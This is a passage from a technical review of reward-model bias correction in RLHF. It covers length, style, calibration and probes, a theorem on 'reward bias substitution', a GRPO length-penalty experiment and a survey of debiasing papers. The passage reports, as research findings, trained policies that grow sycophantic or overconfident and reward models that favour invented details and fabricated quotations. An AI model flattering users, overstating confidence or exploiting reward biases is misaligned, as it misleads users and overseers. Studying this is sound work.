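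The fifth bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that were unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The correlations don't control for answer quality, so these answers may have scored higher because they were better.

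The group considers style, like sycophancy, too complex for a linear correction because style is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt. The table only weakly supports this view of style. One direction accounted for nearly all of the separable style information in four of the five models, and position was harder to detect in two of the models than style was in any of the five. The case that sycophancy resists linear correction is much stronger.

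### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

Huang's group checked their calibration with a pooled correlation, which combines answers to all prompts. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt and is then averaged over prompts. A method can remove one correlation and leave or even create the other.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a simple question and two to a complicated one.

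| Question | Length in tokens | Score | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 1.0 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Simple | 300 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| Complicated | 700 | 3.0 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Complicated | 900 | 3.0 | −1.2 | 1.8 |

Before the correction, length does not affect the scores of two answers to the same question. The pooled correlation between length and score is still 0.95, because the complicated question has both longer answers and higher scores. The best straight line through the four points rises by 0.003 per token. Subtracting this line, with 500 tokens as the midpoint, brings the pooled correlation to exactly 0. But the longer answer to each question now scores 0.6 lower than the shorter one, so the correction has created a bias against length.

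Best-of-N only compares answers to the same question. It would pick the 100-token answer to the simple question and the 700-token answer to the complicated one, and a longer answer would have to be better by more than 0.6 to win. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. This constant can greatly change the pooled correlation, but it doesn't change which answer is selected. It also has no effect on GRPO or on DPO pairs made from the best and worst answers to one prompt.

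Real reward models can show the same contrast. Fein and colleagues found that reward and length were positively correlated in pooled RewardBench 2 data, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47, for the same four newer models that gave lower rewards to verbose mathematics solutions. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Calibration and probes under best-of-N

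Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested calibration and the length probe on the five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*, which argues more broadly that tests on fixed data can't certify a debiasing method. They used 64 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each AlpacaEval prompt, fitting both corrections on 293 prompts and testing them on the other 512.

Calibration reduced the mean size of the pooled correlation across the five models from 0.316 to 0.037, a success by that measure. The within-prompt correlations, which Fein and colleagues report for each model, look very different. The table's win rates are length-controlled and compare each corrected model's selections with the same model's uncorrected ones, so 50% means no change.

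| Reward model | Correlation before | With calibration | With probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

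After calibration, all four newer models had a negative correlation, and in three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. The same thing happens in the toy example if prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, because the fitted curve is then too steep for comparisons within a prompt. Calibration lowered the win rate for two models, raised it for two and barely changed it for the fifth.

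The probe moved all five correlations towards zero and raised the win rate, which Lamparth and colleagues use as a stand-in for true reward, for four of the five models. The Allen AI model's correlation almost vanished, but its win rate fell to 46.2%, the worst result in the table. A within-prompt correlation near zero therefore does not guarantee better selections. The average can also be near zero when the reward model favours long answers on some prompts and short ones on others.

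The group ran the same test on GSM8K, where a program can check which selected answers are correct. Here calibration moved the within-prompt correlation in the opposite direction. It was already positive for all four newer models and rose to between 0.07 and 0.15. A likely reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the pooled curve slopes down and subtracting it rewards length. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for the Allen AI model and changed by less than a percentage point for the others.

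With the probe, the correlations were almost exactly zero, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points, as expected, since their length bias on these answers was already tiny.

Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so the inventors of the probe were testing a rival method. The set-up also favoured the probe on AlpacaEval. They built the probe from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt, which targets the within-prompt bias directly, but fitted calibration's curve to scores pooled across prompts. The comparison would be fairer if calibration first removed differences between prompts, as in Wang and Shi's combined method for length and prompt bias. It could do this by fitting its curve to each answer's difference from the average score and length for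 its prompt.

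## When debiasing shifts the problem to another feature

A reward model usually has several biases, and they tend to be connected. Hedging makes an answer longer, for example, so a length penalty also penalizes hedging. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias feature changes how much of another the policy produces, without improving its answers. Their best-of-N re-test of calibration and the length probe measured only length and quality, so it couldn't detect substitution. In a separate experiment, they trained policies under a length penalty and also measured stated confidence and sycophancy.

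### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Lamparth's group trained with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward came from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, one of the five in the re-test, minus a charge for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{L(y)}{100}$$

Here $L(y)$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ was 0, 4 or 8. At $\lambda = 8$, a 200-token answer has to score 8 points more than a 100-token answer to earn the same reward. The group trained four policies at each value of $\lambda$, with different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps, used LoRA and a KL weight of 0.02, and cut answers off at 256 tokens.

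To measure confidence, they had each policy answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions and state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers matched the reference answers. For sycophancy, they used the "Are you sure?" test from SycophancyEval. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a right answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one.

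| Measure | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
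| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Drops a right answer when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4 points. Training without the penalty changed neither TriviaQA accuracy nor stated confidence, so the penalty caused both effects. Sycophancy showed no significant trend.

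Lamparth and colleagues describe the penalised policy as overconfident, and its average confidence does exceed its accuracy. That gap grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while average confidence rose by only 0.04.

The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ extends 11 or 12 points either way, while sampling error with 1,000 questions would give about 3. The four runs must therefore have differed a lot, and one or two bad runs could account for much of the average drop. At $\lambda = 4$, neither the lower accuracy nor the higher confidence is clearly distinguishable from no change.

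The strongest penalty, 8, also overcorrected, making answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting policy's. Training without a penalty lengthened answers only from 192 to 204 tokens, perhaps because of the 256-token cap. A penalty of 4 brought them back to 188, about where they started, with no significant harm. Only the penalty of 8 clearly reduced accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about excessive length penalties than about correctly sized ones.

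Fein's group found that this reward model penalised hedging even in correct answers, which is good reason to suspect that it favours confidence. But Lamparth's group did not check whether it favoured confidence in the answers the GRPO policies wrote. They also did not count refusals, which could have lowered TriviaQA accuracy, though they think this is unlikely.

The policy could also have learned behaviours that nobody measured. Lamparth's group cite an audit of the same reward model by Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026), who rewrote answers to add one attribute at a time without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a strong language-model judge disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

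### The mechanism with two features

Lamparth and colleagues explain how such a shift can happen with a simplified model, in which an answer is just a list of feature values. Suppose the starting policy's answers vary in length and confidence, both measured in standard deviations from their average, and follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $c$. As in the sycophancy analysis by Shapira's group, ideal RLHF training multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$:

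$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}y + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,c^{\top}y\Big)$$

Completing the square shows that this is another Gaussian with the same covariance, but with mean $\Sigma c/\beta$ instead of zero. How far a feature's mean moves therefore depends on the feature's own weight and on the weights of every feature correlated with it.

Suppose length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6, because hedged answers are longer. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. Before debiasing, the new means are

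$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.6\\ -0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.7\\ -0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The policy writes longer answers, and its confidence hardly changes. The bonus for confidence raises it by 0.5, but the bonus for length lowers it by 0.6. If debiasing removes the length weight completely, the means become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.6\\ -0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.3\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

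Mean confidence rises from −0.1 to 0.5, although the reward model's weight on confidence is still 0.5. Testing the reward model on fixed answers would show that unchanged weight and a length weight of 0, so the length bias would seem to have been removed without side effects.

Lamparth and colleagues say that optimisation pressure moves from one feature to another. In this example, though, the pressure on confidence was already present, and the length bias had masked its effect. That would also fit the GRPO results, where confidence stayed at its starting level until the group added a penalty.

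An overly strong penalty makes the shift larger. If the correction changed the length weight from 1 to −1, mean length would fall to −1.3 and mean confidence would rise to 1.1. Removing only half the length weight would leave mean confidence at 0.2.

Whether the answers get better or worse depends on how length correlates with accuracy, a third feature that we assume is uncorrelated with confidence. If longer answers from the starting policy tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.3, removing the length weight lowers mean accuracy by 0.3. If the correlation is −0.3, the same correction raises mean accuracy by 0.3.

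Real rewards aren't linear and real answers aren't Gaussian. Lamparth's group repeated the analysis with a reward that curves with length and found the same kinds of outcome. With a curved reward, however, the estimated length weight depends on which answers the experimenters use to estimate it. In one simulation, the estimate was 1.0 on answers of average length and −1.4 on answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter. With the same reward model, starting policy and method, subtracting the first estimate lowered true quality by 0.10, and subtracting the second raised it by 0.14.

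### What tests on fixed answers can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any bias feature other than the targeted one changed.

- Successful mitigation: quality rises and no other bias feature changes.
- Contaminated success: quality rises, but another bias feature changes.
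- Bias substitution: quality falls or stays the same, and another bias feature changes.
- Overcorrection: quality falls and no other bias feature changes.

If nothing changes, they call the correction a silent non-op.

Their main theorem is that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always tell the four listed outcomes apart. The proof uses three features: length, a second bias feature and quality. The reward model gives each a weight of 1, only quality has any real value, and debiasing removes the length weight. The proof compares four cases that differ only in the starting policy, with the same test answers, reward models before and after correction, and KL weight. The table shows the four policies with $\beta = 1$ and one correlation set to 0.25, although the proof allows a range of values for it.

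| Starting policy | Length and second bias | Length and quality | Change in second bias | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The second and third columns are correlations in the starting policy's answers. Every test on fixed answers uses the same answers and rewards in all four cases, so it must give the same result each time, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. Adding more pairs or a section on sycophancy to the test doesn't distinguish the cases.

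A score that doesn't involve the starting policy can't reveal a difference that lies in the starting policy. This matters because RewardBench, RM-Bench and the accuracy score of RewardBench 2 are all tests of this kind, and developers use them to choose reward models for many different policies.

The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's answers, that no feature duplicates another, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. The last assumption is doubtful for some real features, since an answer of ten characters can't contain twenty exclamation marks, for example. The theorem also assumes single-turn conversations and training that reaches the ideal solution of the RLHF objective.

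The test answers must also come from a source other than the starting policy. If experimenters sample them from that policy and know $\beta$, they can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would generate. Lamparth's group count this as a policy-level test, but it becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely generates.

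The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Scores on fixed pairs could still help developers predict how the resulting policies will behave.

The definition counts any change in another bias feature as redirection, even a reduction that most people would consider an improvement. In cases B and C, for example, the second bias shrinks from 1.5 to 1.0. The proof doesn't depend on counting reductions as redirection. With a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the second bias would grow from 0.5 to 1.0 and the outcomes would have the same labels.

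A separate problem is that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while training also depends on the size of the difference. Doubling every reward doesn't change accuracy, but it affects the policy in the same way as halving $\beta$. Debiasing usually changes the spread of the scores too. In the two-feature example, removing the length weight cuts the standard deviation of the reward from 0.81 to 0.50. If developers then rescaled the rewards to their old spread, mean confidence would rise to 0.81 instead of 0.5. The group therefore wants papers to report the spread before and after correction.

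A second theorem is that experimenters can always assign the right label if they know how true quality and each bias feature differ between the two trained policies. This follows directly from the definitions, and it also holds for DPO because the label depends only on the policies. In practice, nobody can measure true quality directly, and the label covers only the features that someone thought to measure.

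Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena test policies, so they can estimate quality. But they don't report changes in other bias features, which would be needed to tell whether an improvement came with more bias in another feature.

### How well reward-model scores predict policies

Several groups have compared fixed-pair scores with the results of optimisation to see how often the scores mislead in practice. Wen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), conclude that accuracy has a weak positive correlation with policy performance and that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies.

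According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, Wen's group trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. They optimised a policy against each one, with best-of-N and with PPO, and treated each of the other reward models in turn as the true reward. RewardBench accuracy had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. A moderate KL penalty raised the PPO correlation to 0.67. Including more answers per prompt in the test raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

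A correlation of 0.61 is useful, but these reward models differed in quality by design. A debiased reward model usually differs much less from its original, so accuracy probably predicts less well which of the two will produce the better policy. The "true" rewards in this experiment also came from reward models, which may share some biases with the ones being tested.

Ivison and colleagues (2024) give a contrary example in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. According to Lamparth's group, Ivison and colleagues used four reward models to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average on later tests, while one that scored 73.6 produced the best policy. However, the averages were within 1.2 points of each other, each came from a single run, and the larger reward models had a lower KL weight. This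 is weak evidence of a reversal, but it shows that a RewardBench score 6 points higher needn't produce a visibly better policy.

A policy can also improve when the reward model's accuracy barely changes. In a 2023 experiment by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, extra training on contrasting instructions changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point. Human raters still found the resulting PPO policy more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. This result also came from a single run.

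Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) similarly states that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks doesn't necessarily go with a better policy after RL. It also warns that tuning a reward model for one benchmark can lower its scores on others. The report gives no correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality, so the first claim is expert testimony from the developers' own work more than a measurement.

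Best-of-N results are more encouraging. When Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, used reward models to select answers from a 13-billion-parameter policy on mathematics and programming problems, the reward models with higher RM-Bench scores selected better answers. Malik and colleagues likewise recommend RewardBench 2 for choosing a reward model for best-of-N. For RLHF, they call a good score necessary but insufficient, and advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model and data instead of downloading the finished model.

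The correlations are lower still when a reward model must predict one particular user's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with at most 0.14 for the two alternatives. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and if so, chance could explain all of them. The benchmark scored about 0.92 on NDCG, another ranking measure, but the alternatives scored 0.66 to 0.70 despite having almost no rank correlation.

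*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason for the gap. During RLHF, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other prompts and other models' answers can be misleading. Debiasing adds to this problem because the policy learns to write different answers with the corrected reward model than it would have with the original.

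None of these studies compared reward models before and after debiasing. So they show how far to trust a fixed-pair score in general, but not whether it predicts better or worse for a reward model whose main change is a weaker bias.

### Length and sycophancy

According to the theory, side effects depend on correlations between features in the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues measured the correlation between length and sycophancy in an existing dataset from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They used 2,000 posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and 14,375 answers to them from eight language models. A language model had labelled whether each answer endorsed what the poster did.

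Endorsing answers were on average 124.5 characters shorter than other answers (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for differences between models and between posts. This makes sense, since an answer that tells someone they were wrong usually has to explain why. Endorsing answers were also shorter in the raw averages for six of the eight models.

The dataset also contains each model's separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the author was at fault. Sycophantic verdicts had no reliable association with the length of the longer answer, which was 15.0 characters shorter when the verdict was sycophantic, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer. The two labels agreed on only 72.1% of answers, so the result depends on how one defines sycophancy.

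Lamparth's group also had to infer from the data which value of the judge's label meant endorsement. They probably got it right, because the opposite reading would put agreement with the verdicts at 27.9%.

A length penalty could turn this correlation into a reward for flattery. The 124.5-character difference is about 31 tokens, at about four characters per token, so the strongest GRPO penalty would give the endorsing answer an advantage of about 2.5 points for its length alone. But the GRPO experiment tested sycophancy only by challenging answers to factual questions, so it doesn't show whether the penalised policies became more likely to take the user's side in a personal conflict.

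Other work suggests the opposite, that reducing length bias might also reduce sycophancy. Lamparth's group reports that *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi and colleagues, 2026) found answers exploiting sycophancy and answers exploiting length in nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representation. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also recognised the other, and a policy trained to exploit only length became worse on both biases.

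Developers therefore can't assume that a length correction will reduce or increase sycophancy. In DIR's joint experiment, the length and sycophancy penalties each weakened the other's effect, which also suggests that the two features are hard to treat separately. However, the experiment represented sycophancy only as a planted phrase.

### Thirty papers on debiasing

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in RLHF and DPO to find out how often researchers check for side effects. None reported enough information to establish a clean success as Lamparth and colleagues define it.

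In five of the 30 papers, true quality fell in at least one setting. These papers are from Singhal's, Park's, Bu's, Huang's and Fein's groups, and most of them also report settings where debiasing helped. Huang's and Fein's papers are included because of Lamparth's best-of-N re-test. Fein's probe raised the win rate for four of the five reward models in that re-test, but a single bad result was enough for inclusion.

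Another 12 papers reported better policy quality but didn't track a stated set of other bias features. The remaining 13 didn't measure how policy quality changed. No surveyed paper measured the confidence of its trained policies, although confidence is one of the features that a length correction is most likely to change.

Researchers do find such side effects when they look for them. In one of the DPO experiments by Shinoda's group, both a fixed length penalty and calibration slightly increased the number of exclamation marks. The increase did no obvious harm, but it would count as contaminated success if the answers were otherwise better.

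### What the extra measurements would cost

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any proposed debiasing method with best-of-N or a short run of PPO or GRPO, using two starting policies from different model families, and reporting changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality doesn't improve, they recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction went too far, but if none does, the correction has probably removed something useful.

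Part of this takes little extra work. Experimenters who use best-of-N can generate the candidate answers once and use any number of reward models to choose among them. A program can count tokens, lists and exclamation marks in the chosen answers. Confidence and sycophancy need separate test questions, but the GRPO experiment used only 1,000 for one and 500 for the other. Researchers who already train policies could add these measurements without training anything else.

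Full training runs need much more compute. Two reward models, two starting policies and four seeds make 16 runs, and each additional correction strength adds eight. Lamparth's group limited the compute by using a small policy, LoRA and 600 steps, and each run fitted on one rented GPU. Their experiment still falls short of their advice, since it used one reward model, one starting policy and one set of prompts. They also didn't measure formatting or politeness.

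Tracking more features also makes it harder to show that debiasing worked without side effects. If experimenters test ten unrelated features at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has. Lamparth's group accepts such false alarms to avoid missing a real side effect. Reporting how large each change is, and whether it makes the answers worse, would be more informative than applying a label that covers both a few exclamation marks and a 15-point loss of accuracy.

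The survey doesn't overturn the positive results of earlier experiments. Human raters preferred ODIN's answers to equally long answers from policies trained with a length penalty, and RRM's shorter answers won more often than the ordinary reward model's even without length control. If those judgements reflect true quality, the answers improved, whether the success was clean or contaminated.

It is harder to tell whether the judgements reflect quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, so a policy that became more confident and less accurate might still win comparisons. The GRPO experiment can't show whether this happened, because no one compared the policies' open-ended answers.

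Tests with known correct answers are less vulnerable to this problem, and some earlier experiments used them. In the DIR experiments, PPO with the length-debiased reward model raised the SFT policy's accuracy on TriviaQA by 4 points, where the heavily penalised GRPO policies lost 15 points. Li's group didn't measure stated confidence, so their policies may have become overconfident in other ways. But DIR's correction was much milder than the strongest GRPO penalty, and it shortened answers without the same loss of factual accuracy.
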